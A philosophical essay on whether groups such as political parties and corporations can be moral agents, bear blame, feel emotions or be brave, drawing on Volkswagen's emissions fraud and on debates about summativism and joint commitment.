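For Miller, a joint action consists of several individual actions directed at one end, which each person has and believes the others have too. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs each want the sofa upstairs and each lift one side. The end is "collective" only in the sense that each of them has it and neither expects to reach it alone. Large organisations have layers of such actions. In a battle, gunners jointly shell a position and infantry jointly advance on it, and both joint actions are parts of the larger one of winning the battle. Similarly, each member of an executive votes with the shared aim that the policy the procedure selects will become the party's policy.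 So Miller can explain how the three-premise executive came to back a tax that no member wanted, without adding a fourth agent who wanted it.

Ludwig starts from grammar. "Ahmed moved the table" means that there was an event in which the table moved and Ahmed was its agent. "They moved the table" can mean either that each of them moved it separately, or that there was one event in which the table moved and each of them, and nobody else, was an agent of it. "They" doesn't refer to an extra agent on either reading.

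A party's announcement is harder to explain as the members' action, because only one person speaks. Ludwig calls acting on a group's behalf in this way proxy agency. The members accept rules that give a spokesperson her role, so when she speaks within that role, her words count as the party's announcement, much as a lawyer's signature can bind a client. The members contribute by maintaining the role, even if they do nothing while she speaks.

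If these accounts succeed, they support the claim that groups are not agents by removing the main reason to believe that they are. But they do not prove it, because a party could still meet the usual definition of an agent even if we can describe its acts in terms of its members.

Policies that nobody chose are a harder case for both accounts. Hess points out that companies rely on specialists who rarely have time to meet. One department settles the design, another the tax position and another the suppliers, and the company ends up with a policy that no one considered as a whole. She adds that Miller acknowledges his account is not well suited to action on this scale. A defender of Miller could reply that such a policy is a result and not an act, like a traffic jam. This is plausible if the company drops the policy once someone notices it, but less so if the company goes on to fund it, defend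 it in public and discipline staff who depart from it.

Another difficulty for Ludwig's account is that most people who work for a large company never agreed to anything as broad as the company's decisions.

### Volkswagen

Engineers at Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with "defeat devices", which detected emissions tests and made the exhaust look cleaner than it was on the road. The company sold cars that polluted far beyond the legal limits, and some people presumably fell ill or died as a result. US regulators exposed the fraud in 2015.

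Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that Volkswagen itself was not responsible for the fraud. In earlier work with William Laufer, he defended the opposite view of corporate action. Unlike Velasquez, he does not deny that groups can have beliefs and intentions, and he accepts for the sake of argument that Pettit has shown that such groups exist. He asks which people make up the group agent that committed the fraud, and argues that on any good answer, that group is not Volkswagen.

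Strudler says that if Volkswagen is just its management, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the managers. For corporate blame to add something, the agent must also include the ordinary employees, and something must connect them to what the managers did.

To show how hard this is, Strudler imagines three pirates who seize a ship and enslave its crew. The pirates agree to head south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck and know nothing about it. The pirates turned the ship, perhaps as a group, but the crew had no part in it, nor did any prisoners in the brig. Strudler grants that a company is not a slave ship. Still, most of Volkswagen's employees fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch, and the people behind the fraud hid it from them.

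Strudler then looks at what might connect these employees to the fraud, starting with Pettit's proposal that members commit to standing behind what their spokespersons say. He thinks an electrician at Volkswagen makes no such commitment. She accepts orders about wiring, but she could reasonably complain if her manager told her to clean the toilets, and she has no say over which cars the company makes. Even if she had promised loyalty, it would be foolish to promise it to a crime. Staying in the job doesn't amount to approval either. Someone may work at an arms factory because she needs the money and protest at weekends against its exports.

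Strudler thinks French's appeal to a decision structure fails too. Anyone can draw an organisation chart that puts himself, a stranger and Boris Johnson in one company and lets him break the law. If he then sprays graffiti on a city hall, the three of them have not done it together. French would say that real employees differ from names on a sham chart. But suppose Volkswagen fires Gustav, who trims its trees, and then hires his new firm to trim the same trees. It seems arbitrary to count the trimming as Volkswagen's act only while Gustav was an employee.

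Strudler thinks the most promising proposal comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman distinguishes a kernel of people who support an organisation's rules from a penumbra of people who merely go along with them, for instance to get paid. Strudler agrees that the managers may form a group agent, since they plan and negotiate with one another and shape the rules. But Gustav the contractor also follows instructions to get paid, and he deals with security and the finance office much as a seat fitter does. If such dealings make the seat fitter part of the agent, they should make Gustav part of it too.

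Strudler concludes that some managers and the engineers they enlisted may have been a responsible group agent, but that the corporation was not. He also concludes that prosecutors should stop charging corporations with crimes. His paper therefore supports the narrower view that the group agents we find in big companies are smaller than the companies, not the view that only individuals are moral agents.

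The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone who makes up an agent must have some tie to each thing the agent does. A person can tell a lie without her feet being involved. Strudler would say that employees, unlike feet, have wills of their own, and that it is unfair to include them in the wrongdoer. But blaming Volkswagen does not mean blaming its electricians, just as criticising a university's admissions policy does not mean criticising its gardeners. Hess also defines members as the people whose actions regularly shape the company's commitments and are shaped by them, regardless of commitment or who pays them. Some contractors might pass this test and some employees might fail it, and Hess accepts that there will be unclear cases. This greatly weakens the example of Gustav, though it is doubtful how much a seat fitter shapes the company's commitments.

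Blaming management can also leave more to say, because managers change. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days of the scandal, and someone else was in charge when the company pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017. Blaming the managers of 2015 does not tell us who should change the company's practices in 2017. *Are corporations moral agents* (2015), a post from the University of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, considers whether Volkswagen might be a stubborn group agent, one whose commitment to beating competitors always outweighs the law and the environment. If so, it might be right to force the company to consider environmental damage explicitly in its decisions, a little as therapy works on a person's motives.

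That diagnosis needs evidence about the company's culture, and the evidence is mixed. *Lie of Emission* (2021) finds that Volkswagen's management culture and governance contributed to the fraud. But it reports that carmakers around the world cheated on emissions, and it puts much of the blame on incentives in corporate law. The more widespread the cheating was, the weaker the fraud is as evidence about Volkswagen in particular.

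Strudler's argument depends on workers who have no say and who joined for the wage, so it may not extend to every group. He considers the objection that German law gives employees a voice in running companies, and replies that it is unclear how much of a voice they get. A political party is different, because most of its members join to support its aims and many vote on its platform. They have roughly the tie that Strudler says the electrician lacks. So someone could accept everything he says about Volkswagen and still think that a party can be brave.

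### Whether group agents are fictions

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Irina Spiegel (2026) makes no such concession to Pettit. She sets List and Pettit's theory against the work of Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares cooperation in apes and young children. Tomasello thinks that when chimpanzees hunt monkeys, each wants the meat for itself, and the strongest usually gets most of it. Early humans had to hunt together or starve, so they learned to share a goal and divide up the roles. Much later, in groups too large for everyone to know everyone else, they learned to follow common norms with strangers. Spiegel sees in this only individuals adjusting their intentions to one another. For her, a norm is the result of combining individual intentions by some rule, often a form of majority rule.

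List and Pettit say that treating a group as one agent often gives the simplest explanation of what it does. Spiegel answers that simplicity is a matter of convenience. Thermodynamics describes a gas more simply than a record of every particle would, but physicists can derive its laws from the behaviour of the particles. Her comparison seems to help her opponents at least as much. When physicists explained temperature by the motion of particles, they did not conclude that gases have no temperature. List and Pettit likewise hold that a group has attitudes, though these depend entirely on what its members contribute.

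Spiegel also objects to the step from the impossibility theorem to a group mind. If a way of combining opinions gives inconsistent results, she says, the members can relax one of the conditions, or we can say that they failed to form a group view, so we don't have to add a new mind. She is right that the theorem does not show that there is one. But List and Pettit also recommend relaxing a condition, so the two sides disagree less than she suggests. They disagree about whether a group that has relaxed a condition, and now keeps its views consistent, is an agent. That depends on whether functionalism is true, and the theorem does not settle that question.

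*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* raises a related puzzle with the example of a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Two want a replacement, but two want to keep the first programme and two want to keep the second. Nobody would call the viewers irrational, because a different pair makes up each majority. The same pattern in a court looks irrational only if we already think of the court as a single thing. So Pettit seems to need a group agent before the problem that is supposed to create one can arise.

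Pettit can reply that the judges, unlike the viewers, each intend that they pursue a purpose together, so each has a reason of her own to prevent contradictory rulings. The paper accepts this reply but questions whether the judges could fix the problem without already acting as a group agent. This doubt seems answerable, since two people can agree to marry without already being married, and three judges can likewise agree on a voting rule as individuals with a shared end, in the way Miller describes.

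Lars Moen's objection to List and Pettit is more practical. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) argues that the real agents are individuals, and elsewhere Moen denies that treating groups as agents helps us predict what they do, because members vote strategically. In the executive with two premises, sincere votes on the premises would commit the party to the tax. Brown believes the tax is right but opposes it because he doubts the party can survive, and he can block it by pretending to think it is wrong. The party's official view is then that the tax is wrong, although two of its three leaders believe it is right. To explain the vote we have to mention Brown's strategy, because the party's "belief" does not explain it.

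This account of the vote is hard to dispute, but its implications for the party's later conduct are less clear. Once the party has said that the tax is wrong, its candidates will have to defend that position, and voters will complain if the party changes course for no reason. The position itself may therefore explain what the party does next, even if Brown's trick explains how the party came to hold it. Moen, in any case, leaves open whether we may hold some groups responsible.

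In a 2014 article, Pettit distinguished and answered three versions of the charge that group agents are fictions. Some people, like Velasquez, think that talk of group agents is a metaphor. Pettit can reply that a metaphor for the members' opinions should follow those opinions, whereas a party can hold a view that all its leaders reject. Others think that the agency belongs to whoever has authority to speak for the group, a view with roots in Thomas Hobbes. Pettit accepts that such a group is an agent only in a redundant sense, but he denies that every group works like that. Still others, like Spiegel and Moen, think that group agents are not needed to explain society. Pettit's position is weakest here, because neither side has shown how much an explanation in terms of individuals would leave out. His best reply is that people make contracts with organisations and hold them to their word,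 which nobody can do with a fictional character.

### Who suffers when a group takes the blame

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, John Hasnas assumes Pettit is right that corporations can bear moral responsibility, but argues that we still should not hold them responsible. He gives two reasons: doing so achieves nothing useful that we could not achieve in other ways, and it conflicts with the values of a liberal society.

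Hasnas argues the case by elimination. We can punish guilty employees whether or not their company is a moral agent. Courts can make a company pay for damage it did not culpably cause, and governments can regulate it. The public can still call it greedy as shorthand for describing its people. Hasnas thinks that corporate moral responsibility would add only a licence to punish the company criminally. He argues that such punishment always harms other people too, through higher prices for customers, lost jobs for workers and lost savings for shareholders, though most of them did nothing wrong.

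Hasnas's main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The firm survived the guilty plea of the partner in charge of the Enron account, who admitted obstructing justice, but collapsed because of its own indictment. By Hasnas's count, the indictment eliminated 85,000 jobs worldwide. The US Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, after the firm had already collapsed.

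Defenders of corporate punishment reply that prison also harms the innocent, including prisoners' children. Hasnas answers that we regret the harm to the children and try to limit it, whereas a fine is meant to hurt shareholders so that they will demand better conduct. He also does not accept that shareholders agreed to the risk, because knowing that you will face unfair treatment does not make it fair. Strudler, another sceptic, disagrees with Hasnas here, and thinks the company's money may pay for its managers' crimes because shareholders take on that risk when they invest.

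Hasnas gives a strong reason to be careful with large fines, but there are other ways to act on blame. French proposed in 1985 that courts order guilty companies to publicise their offences, so that the punishment would be mainly shame. Employees would still suffer some harm, though probably less than if the company collapsed. And if a form of punishment is unjust, that is a reason to respond to a guilty company differently, but it doesn't show that the company isn't guilty.

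Spiegel shares the worry about innocent people and adds that group blame protects the guilty. Her example is the penalty of about five billion dollars that US regulators imposed on Facebook for violating users' privacy. Nobody controls who is hurt by such a penalty, she says, and it may be a worker who knew nothing about the violations and loses a job. Meanwhile, she adds, no one looks closely enough at the people at the top. One case behind Velasquez's work is similar. National Semiconductor, an American chip maker, pleaded guilty in 1984 after its staff faked tests on chips for the military. It accepted responsibility as a company but would not name the people involved.

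List and Pettit, by contrast, think that blaming a group gives its members a reason to keep their leaders in check, since members who fail to do so will share the responsibility. Spiegel finds this unfair to people with no power to check anyone. She is surely right about a cleaner at Facebook, but holding a political party's members responsible is more reasonable, because they can vote its leaders out.

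Blaming a group does not in itself excuse anyone. *Responsibility of Groups* holds both the group and its members responsible, and Hess argues that her account reveals more ways in which members can be at fault, because it traces how they build up a company's commitments. Even Hasnas agrees that corporate responsibility would add to individual responsibility, not replace it. The danger is that prosecutors may settle with a company instead of trying its managers, because a settlement is quicker. But they can do both. In 2017, when Volkswagen pleaded guilty, US courts also sent two of its employees to prison.

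## Whether moral agency and courage require feelings

The two Volkswagen employees who went to prison over the emissions fraud could feel guilty about it. Most people assume that Volkswagen itself could not, and some philosophers conclude that it makes no sense to blame the company. By a parallel argument, no political party can be brave, because a brave person feels fear and acts well in spite of it, and a party feels nothing.

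Both arguments assume that groups have no feelings, but one could succeed while the other fails. For example, something that cannot feel guilty might be unfit for blame but still have an admirable character.

### Blame and guilt

Amy Sepinwall, of the Wharton School, argues that even if a company is a moral agent, it cannot be blameworthy, because only something that can feel guilt is a proper target of blame. She suggests in INSEAD Knowledge that we may blame people partly to give them the sinking feeling that comes with reproach. She still does not want companies to escape punishment. In *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, a 2021 interview in Corporate Crime Reporter, she says that damaging a company can indirectly punish its senior managers, since the company is their project and they probably do deserve blame.

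Sepinwall also thinks that telling right from wrong takes emotion, because to judge an act we have to imagine being on the receiving end of it, drawing on memories of how similar things felt. This challenges the idea that groups can be moral agents at all. A party considering a fuel tax can ask rural drivers what the tax would do to them and make its decision depend on their answers, but it would have to rely on its members to imagine the drivers' lives.

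The usual evidence that feelings matter to moral agency comes from psychopaths. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm recount in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* that some philosophers exclude psychopaths from the moral community even though they can hold a conversation. David Shoemaker's explanation is that psychopaths understand moral reasons but cannot care about other people, so the reasons do not move them. Some critics think many companies fit the same profile. But Shoemaker also argues that autistic people who do not empathise in the usual way can work out moral demands by other routes and act on them. Perhaps an agent must be moved by moral reasons, but the usual emotions are only one way for that to happen.

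In *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, Baddorf (2016) makes the argument from guilt more precise by dividing responsibility into Shoemaker's three kinds.

| Kind of responsibility | Fitting response | Can groups have it, according to Baddorf? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Admiration or disdain for someone's character | Yes |
| Answerability | Pleasure or disappointment at someone's judgment | Yes |
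| Accountability | Anger or gratitude at how someone treated us | No |

Someone who feels the kind of anger in the last row wants more than an apology and better behaviour. If a friend humiliates you, you want them to feel some of what you felt. Baddorf thinks a company is not a proper target of this anger because it cannot feel anything. Shoemaker (2019) similarly holds that companies can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities that would make them fit targets of angry blame.

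Baddorf goes further and argues that groups have no minds. He adopts Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel's theory that a state is mental only if it is conscious or has the right connections to conscious states. Your memory of your first school counts as mental even when you are not thinking about it, because it can feed into your conscious thoughts. A printed sentence about the school does not count as mental. A party's records and policies are about the world too, but the party has no conscious thoughts of its own for them to connect to. Functionalists will reject this theory, since they define mental states by what the states do.

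Baddorf argues against group accountability but readily grants that groups can have characters that deserve admiration. To call a group brave is to admire its character, so his argument does not rule out group courage unless courage itself requires feeling.

Vinit Haksar's *Moral agents* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes two views of whether collectives can be moral agents. On the stricter, Kantian view, a moral agent needs an inner life of its own, because only a being with one can deserve to suffer. If Stalin was a moral agent in this sense, it could be fair for him to suffer in hell, but not even God could send the International Monetary Fund there. On the looser view, derived from David Hume, we may praise or blame anyone whose conduct reflects a lasting character, and groups can have such a character. Hume compared the self to a republic, whose members change over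 time.

Haksar also gives a reason to be wary of the looser view. During the partition of India, Hindus and Muslims attacked innocent people because they believed these people shared the character of co-religionists who had committed atrocities elsewhere. But the victims and the culprits formed only an unstructured group, which would not be an agent under List and Pettit's theory. The Kantian view seems right about deserved suffering, but most people who blame a company want it to admit what it did, pay for the damage and change, all of which it can do without suffering.

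### Guilt without the feeling

Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that a company can have every aspect of guilt that moral agency requires. On their account, a guilty person believes she is to blame for something bad and keeps thinking about it. She is sad or angry with herself, accepts rebukes, compensates the victims and becomes inclined to change her ways. She does these things because she did wrong, not merely to protect her reputation.

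Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme, that starts making steel additives. A competitor publishes evidence that the new production line has polluted a river. After a quick investigation, Acme's board votes unanimously that the company is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and begins the expensive work of assessing the damage in order to repair it. Employees also develop more careful habits without anyone telling them to. Björnsson and Hess point out that all this could happen even if every member privately believed the accusation was false.

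It is hard to tell from this story whether Acme acts out of guilt or fear of bad publicity, because the investigation follows a public outcry and the donations are "highly publicized". Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may apologise simply because its policy is to apologise for harm. The policy may have begun as a way to protect the company's image, but human guilt may have strategic origins too. That is fair, but the case for guilt would be more convincing if Acme had discovered the pollution itself and reported it when no one else was likely to find out.

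Björnsson and Hess also consider the objection that guilt must be painful, since indignant people want the offender to suffer a little and a company cannot suffer. They doubt that moral agency requires pain, but they add that pain suits indignation because it is disruptive and people want to avoid it. When a company tries to change its values, the new values will conflict with its old habits and plans. This conflict is also disruptive, and the company has reason to avoid it.

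Baddorf replies that Björnsson and Hess's account captures answerability but misses accountability. A gym teacher might embarrass a pupil for playing badly so that the pupil concentrates, apologises to his teammates and does better next time. The embarrassment has the function that Björnsson and Hess assign to guilt, but nobody has done anything morally wrong. Baddorf says that a morally angry person wants the offender to feel pain for another reason, as part of understanding what the victim went through.

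Victims often want remorse, as Baddorf recognizes, but blame may still be appropriate without it. Suppose a man whose medication dulls his emotions cheats a friend, then admits it unprompted, pays her back and never does it again. She may wish he felt remorse, but she would still think he had been to blame. Baddorf could reply that the man is less accountable than most people but still has some capacity to feel, whereas a company has none. If so, one kind of anger at companies is inappropriate, but the other parts of blame still apply to them.

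Some sentimentalists, who think that moral emotions are part of what makes agents responsible, object that a party cannot derive guilt from its members' votes in the way it derives a policy. On List and Pettit's model, a group can derive its opinions from its members' opinions because opinions are about propositions, which can follow from one another. Guilt and indignation are about agents, which cannot. This would be a serious problem if votes were the only source of a group's attitudes, but Acme's carefulness comes from habits and policies and does not need to be derived from anything.

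In a 2018 article, Hess defended the bolder claim that a company could, without being conscious, be the kind of moral agent Immanuel Kant described. Kant thought that moral agents act on principles, such as "break promises when they become burdensome", and can test a principle by asking whether everyone could act on it. A political party's executive can write down the party's principle, test it and drop it if it fails. Haksar's Kantian would object that this leaves out the self that deserves praise. Kant does describe a man who helps others out of duty though he feels no sympathy for them, which fits Hess's view, but Kant also thought that duty moves people through a feeling of respect. Even if Hess is right that a company could be a moral agent of this kind, merely having and pursuing goals does not make it one, and many real companies may not qualify.

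### Fear in a ship's crew

The philosopher Bryce Huebner argued in 2011 that some groups really have emotions, including fear. His example is a ship's crew that functions as a frightened creature would, though no sailor is afraid. A lookout might report an object ahead, a navigator might plot its course, and an engineer might change speed when ordered to. Each does a routine job and sees only part of the situation. But the crew as a whole drops what it was doing, gathers information about the threat and turns the ship away, which is roughly what fear makes an animal do.

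If this is fear, a party can have it too. Suppose a forecast predicts that the fuel tax will lose the party forty seats. Committees reopen the question, campaign staff draft a weaker version of the policy, and the party moves money to the threatened seats. The forecast pulls the party towards retreat, as fear pulls a person. If nothing in the party responds to the forecast, its persistence looks more like the fearlessness that Aristotle thought mad. But if the party feels the pull, in this functional sense, and keeps the tax because the executive judges it worth losing forty seats, it has handled the danger as a brave person would.

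We admire a bomb-disposal officer even if she has done the job so often that her hands no longer shake, but we would think less of her if she had forgotten that bombs explode. This example answers the objection that a brave person must overcome terror and that we admire her for doing so. It suggests that courage requires the agent to understand the danger in a way that could make it turn back, and that human beings usually gain this understanding through fear. However, the officer can still feel fear on other occasions and a party never can, so the comparison does not settle whether courage requires feelings.

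### Whether a group could be conscious

Another reply to Baddorf is that groups do have experiences. Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, notes that Baddorf's argument gives defenders of group responsibility a reason to try this reply.

In 2018, List tentatively argued against group consciousness using integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together carry information that they do not carry separately. The parts of a brain affect one another constantly and in fine detail, while the members of a party interact only through emails and occasional meetings. On the standard version of the theory, when one system is part of another, only the more integrated of the two is conscious. The party would therefore not be conscious, because each of its members is more integrated than it is. Both List and Huebner allow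 that some other kind of group could be conscious, but Huebner suspects that it might need far faster connections between people than any we have.

Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. The United States also has a vast number of parts that exchange information, monitor the country's condition and respond to threats. To answer the objection that these parts are separate people, Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who talk and behave as we do but have colonies of ants in their heads instead of brains. He thinks it would be prejudiced to deny that they are conscious just because of what is inside their heads. He does not commit to materialism, so the argument may be as much a reason to reject materialism as to believe that the United States is conscious.

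In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler (2023) replies that the argument shows only how little we understand consciousness. We know that people are conscious and have good reason to think that companies are not, so a theory that says otherwise is probably wrong. Kenneth Silver is more cautious. He points out that companies are so unlike us that we may be bad at imagining their experiences, and that we could be doing serious wrong by ignoring them. Leffler answers that giving companies the moral standing of people is also risky, because it would probably harm people and animals. Rocks are also very unlike us, and we do not take that as a reason to suspect that they have feelings.

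Even if Schwitzgebel's conclusion were true, it would do little to settle whether a group can be courageous. A conscious country might have experiences very different from ours, and his argument does not show that it would feel afraid when in danger.

Stephanie Collins proposes a more modest kind of group experience. *I, Volkswagen* (Collins 2022) begins with a puzzle for functionalists. They treat organisations as something like complicated robots, but we do not blame robots. Collins argues that this is because blame requires moral self-awareness, a conscious grasp that one is doing, has done or will do wrong. Her 2023 book divides this into three parts. A robot could have the concept of wrongness, by labelling some of its limits "what morality requires". It could also represent itself as the one breaking them, and move to correct itself. But according to Collins, present-day machines lack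 the conscious grasp.

In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins argues that organisations can have feelings because their members do. She treats members as material parts of an organisation, as an engine is part of a motorcycle. On her view, when members feel guilt as members, and not just about their private lives, the organisation literally feels guilt. The account seems to extend to fear. The delegates who voted by secret ballot had little to fear for themselves, but they could be afraid for the party, which is the kind of fear a party would need to be brave.

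It is hard to show that the feeling belongs to the party as well as to the delegate. Wholes share only some of the properties of their parts. A car with a dented door is dented, but a car with a two-inch screw in it is not two inches long. Baddorf, discussing a different theory, gives a reason to think that experience, like the screw's length, does not pass from part to whole. Some philosophers think that if a man with a poor memory relies on a notebook, the notebook becomes part of his mind. Even if they are right, Baddorf says, the only mind is the man's, and the man and notebook together do not have a second one. In the same way, a party's files might be part of the minds of the people who use them without giving the party a mind.

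Leffler objects that if companies felt guilt and shame through their members, those feelings should matter as much as any human being's, yet nobody worries about humiliating a company. Collins could answer this well by saying that the feelings do matter, but we already count them when we worry about the employees, so counting them again for the company would count the same pain twice.

### Companies as zombies

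Leffler defends a middle view, on which companies are like the "zombies" of philosophical thought experiments, which behave just as people do but experience nothing. On this view, companies imitate agents with minds but have no real mental states. The main argument is that if companies were the same type of agent as human beings, we would owe them the same type of moral concern, and we plainly do not.

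In one example, a country's president must settle a wage dispute by either giving workers a five per cent rise or letting their employers keep the money to invest. Both choices would satisfy desires equally, and nothing else would change in the long run. Leffler thinks it obvious that the president should favour the workers. In another example, a man who drives a gas-guzzling car and spreads falsehoods about the climate does as much harm as a coal company. Killing the man would be monstrous, but closing the company seems quite appropriate.

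These judgments are hard to resist, but they mostly concern what we owe to companies as moral patients. Leffler accepts that they show little about whether companies are moral agents. The judgments may also have other explanations. For example, Leffler mentions that companies should not vote, but one reason is that people could gain extra votes by founding more companies. That would be a good reason even if companies had feelings.

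Leffler thinks that companies count for something. They may be "notable", which means that we should take some notice of them but may decide how to treat them in light of our own interests. Leffler suggests that IKEA might be notable in the way a pyramid is. Leffler also thinks it can be useful to blame companies even if they lack the abilities that would make blame fitting. Parents tell small children that they are responsible before it is quite true, and this helps to make it true. Similarly, if people criticise a company often enough, its members may set up an office to review past mistakes, which would bring the company closer to being a real moral agent.

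Leffler calls this kind of blame "bluffing", but angry people don't seem to be bluffing. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him. According to Morrison and colleagues, Twitter users mentioned the airline 1.2 million times on 10 April, eleven times as often as during an earlier controversy over its dress rules. The injury made people angry and the airline's response made them angrier, as if the company had been rude in an argument.

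Morrison and colleagues adopt the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that resentment has to rest on reasons of the right kind. Someone who decides to resent a person because it will have good effects is not holding that person responsible. By that standard, Leffler's bluff looks like blame but is a way of managing companies. Morrison and colleagues focus instead on whether a company can take part in the exchange by recognising people's authority to make the complaint and answering it. They leave open whether any company can.

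A similar worry applies to praise. We might call a party brave only to encourage it, as parents do with a nervous child, and such praise is not evidence of whether the party was brave.

### What people say about group minds

Baddorf and Leffler appeal to common sense when they deny that groups are conscious. Experiments can at least test what most people think. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, also called Acme, on a scale from 1 (sounds weird) to 7 (sounds natural). People found it natural to say that Acme intended to release a product or wanted to change its image, but much stranger to say that it was experiencing great joy or getting depressed. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute thoughts and plans to groups, but not experiences.

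The wording may have influenced the result. The sentences about intentions included what the company intended, but several of those about experience left out what the joy or depression was about. Adam Arico reported in 2010 that sentences about a group's feelings sounded more natural with some context.

The result may also depend on where the participants live. In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) compared people in the United States and Hong Kong and found that the intuition that groups have no experiences depends partly on culture. They conclude that philosophers learn nothing about the nature of consciousness merely from finding group consciousness implausible.

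Such answers may also not be meant literally. Björnsson and Hess cite 2013 work by Mark Phelan and colleagues suggesting that people who say a company feels something may mean that certain people in it do. People may understand "Acme wants a new image" in the same way. If so, high ratings for sentences about wanting do not show that anyone believes in group minds.

Studies like these can show whether people mean it literally when they call a party brave, and whether they expect a brave group to feel anything. They cannot show whether a party has experiences, because they only record how people rate sentences. The findings do weaken arguments that rely on the assumption that everyone already knows groups have no experiences.

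### What a group can lose

Courage requires danger even if it does not require felt fear, and it is unclear whether a political party can be in danger. A fund manager who gambles with her clients' savings is not brave, however calm she is, because the loss will not be hers. If everything at stake in an election belongs to the members and voters, then the party, like the fund manager, risks nothing of its own and is not brave.

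But a party has things to lose that its members do not: seats, donors, members, its place in a governing coalition, and its existence. Whether losing them is a loss to the party depends on what it is trying to do. A campaign formed to pass a single law may lose nothing by dissolving once the law passes, but a party that hopes to govern for decades loses its means of doing so if it collapses. Silver observes that companies may care about different things from us, such as secure assets and the ability to pay shareholders. Losing such things frustrates a group's goals, and in that sense a group can have losses without feeling anything.

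Leffler's argument implies that such losses do not matter much for the group's own sake. We may close a coal company without worrying about what closure does to the company. The party's courage may therefore be less impressive than a soldier's, but it is still possible. A person can be brave in risking a career she would be better off without, so the loss need only be something that she, or the party, has reason to avoid.

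Leaders who risk other people's lives are a harder case. A general who orders an attack from a safe headquarters may need nerve to give the order and live with the result, and he may risk his reputation. But the soldiers face the physical danger, and most of the credit for facing it belongs to them. The army as a whole, unlike the general, risks its own strength, and on Collins's view the soldiers are parts of it. A climber may risk his own fingers as he chooses, but each soldier has a life that matters apart from the army, and some may be conscripts who would leave if they could.

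We can more easily credit a group with courage when the people who bear the danger had a say in accepting it. The purpose of the danger also matters. An army that sacrifices thousands of conscripts only to preserve itself as an institution is at best daring rather than courageous, because the institution matters much less than the people it risked.

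## Group virtue as the virtue or joint commitment of members

When people call an army division brave, most are probably thinking of its soldiers. Soldiers feel fear and risk their lives, and nobody doubts that they can be brave. If a division's bravery is just the bravery of its soldiers, we can call the division brave without deciding whether it has a mind or anything of its own to lose.

In *Collective Virtue*, Byerly and Byerly give a simple version of summativism, on which a group has a virtue if and only if all or most of its members have that virtue, considered apart from their membership in the group.

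*Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* grants that summativism is initially very plausible. Baddorf and McKay attribute its appeal to the wish to avoid group minds, which can sound like spirits separate from the members. Summativism also offers a way to find out whether a division is brave, by getting to know its soldiers. For some groups, the view is plainly right. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker gives the example of people who choose Swedish cars, who can be safety-conscious as a group only because enough of them are safety-conscious individually. She denies only that every group trait works this way.

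### Where a group and its members come apart

In *Collective Epistemic Virtues*, Lahroodi describes a church committee whose members are all open-minded about gay rights. In meetings they keep quiet, either because they want the others to think they are following the church's line or because they fear powerful people outside the committee. The committee dismisses arguments that each member would take seriously in private, so it seems closed-minded even though its members are not.

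The example works just as well for cowardice, and which vice it shows is debatable, because people who keep quiet for fear of their superiors look cowardly as well as closed-minded. A political party might be full of brave people, such as firefighters and whistleblowers, and still drop a good policy after the first bad poll. Fricker adds a case in which the group brings out something useful. The members of a football team are uncompetitive in the rest of their lives but care passionately about winning when they play together for their local club.

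Fricker offers summativists a reply to these cases. Each footballer is competitive on the pitch, even if this is out of character, and the team's competitiveness is the sum of what the players show there. Similarly, the committee's closed-mindedness is the sum of how its members behave in meetings. This reply drops the qualification "considered apart from their membership" but keeps the idea that a group's traits consist of its members' traits.

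Fricker therefore puts more weight on another case, the committee of an amateur dramatic society. The committee cares deeply about the society's future. The committee members live nearby, and as residents they resent the society for occupying the town hall and taking all the parking places every Thursday evening. As private individuals, none of them would be sorry to see it close, but on the committee they do their best for it, as their role requires.

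Fricker explains the case by borrowing the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's term "practical identity" for a role in which someone faces a choice, such as parent, professional or committee member. One person's roles can carry conflicting commitments, and people usually know which of them applies. The football club happens to bring out its players' competitiveness, but anyone who joins the society's committee takes on a commitment to care about the society. Fricker concludes that nothing the members feel apart from the society could add up to the committee's devotion to it.

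Lahroodi also describes two committees with the same members whose different jobs give them different traits. Suppose the same five people form a party's finance committee and its campaign committee. They might be cautious on the first and daring on the second. If a group's character depended only on what its members are like outside it, the two committees would have the same character.

These cases refute the simple formula but do not show what should replace it. Fricker proposes that the members of a virtuous group share a commitment.

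### Joint commitment

Fricker takes the idea of joint commitment from Margaret Gilbert, who set it out in her 1989 book *On Social Facts*. Two people make a joint commitment when each shows the other that she is willing to join forces in pursuing some goal, and this is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know it is out in the open. They then form what Gilbert calls a plural subject. They are committed to pursuing the goal "as a body", which means acting as nearly as they can like one person with that goal.

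In Gilbert's standard example, two people agree to go for a walk together. If one suddenly jumps on a passing bus, she owes the other an explanation. A stranger who happened to be walking beside them could catch the same bus without owing anyone an explanation. A party to a joint commitment can't cancel it alone, and the others may rebuke her if she breaks it. As de Rooij points out, Gilbert does not regard this as a specifically moral right. It resembles our right to reproach ourselves for skipping exercise we had resolved to do. Presumably, then, bank robbers could also rebuke a partner who failed to turn up.

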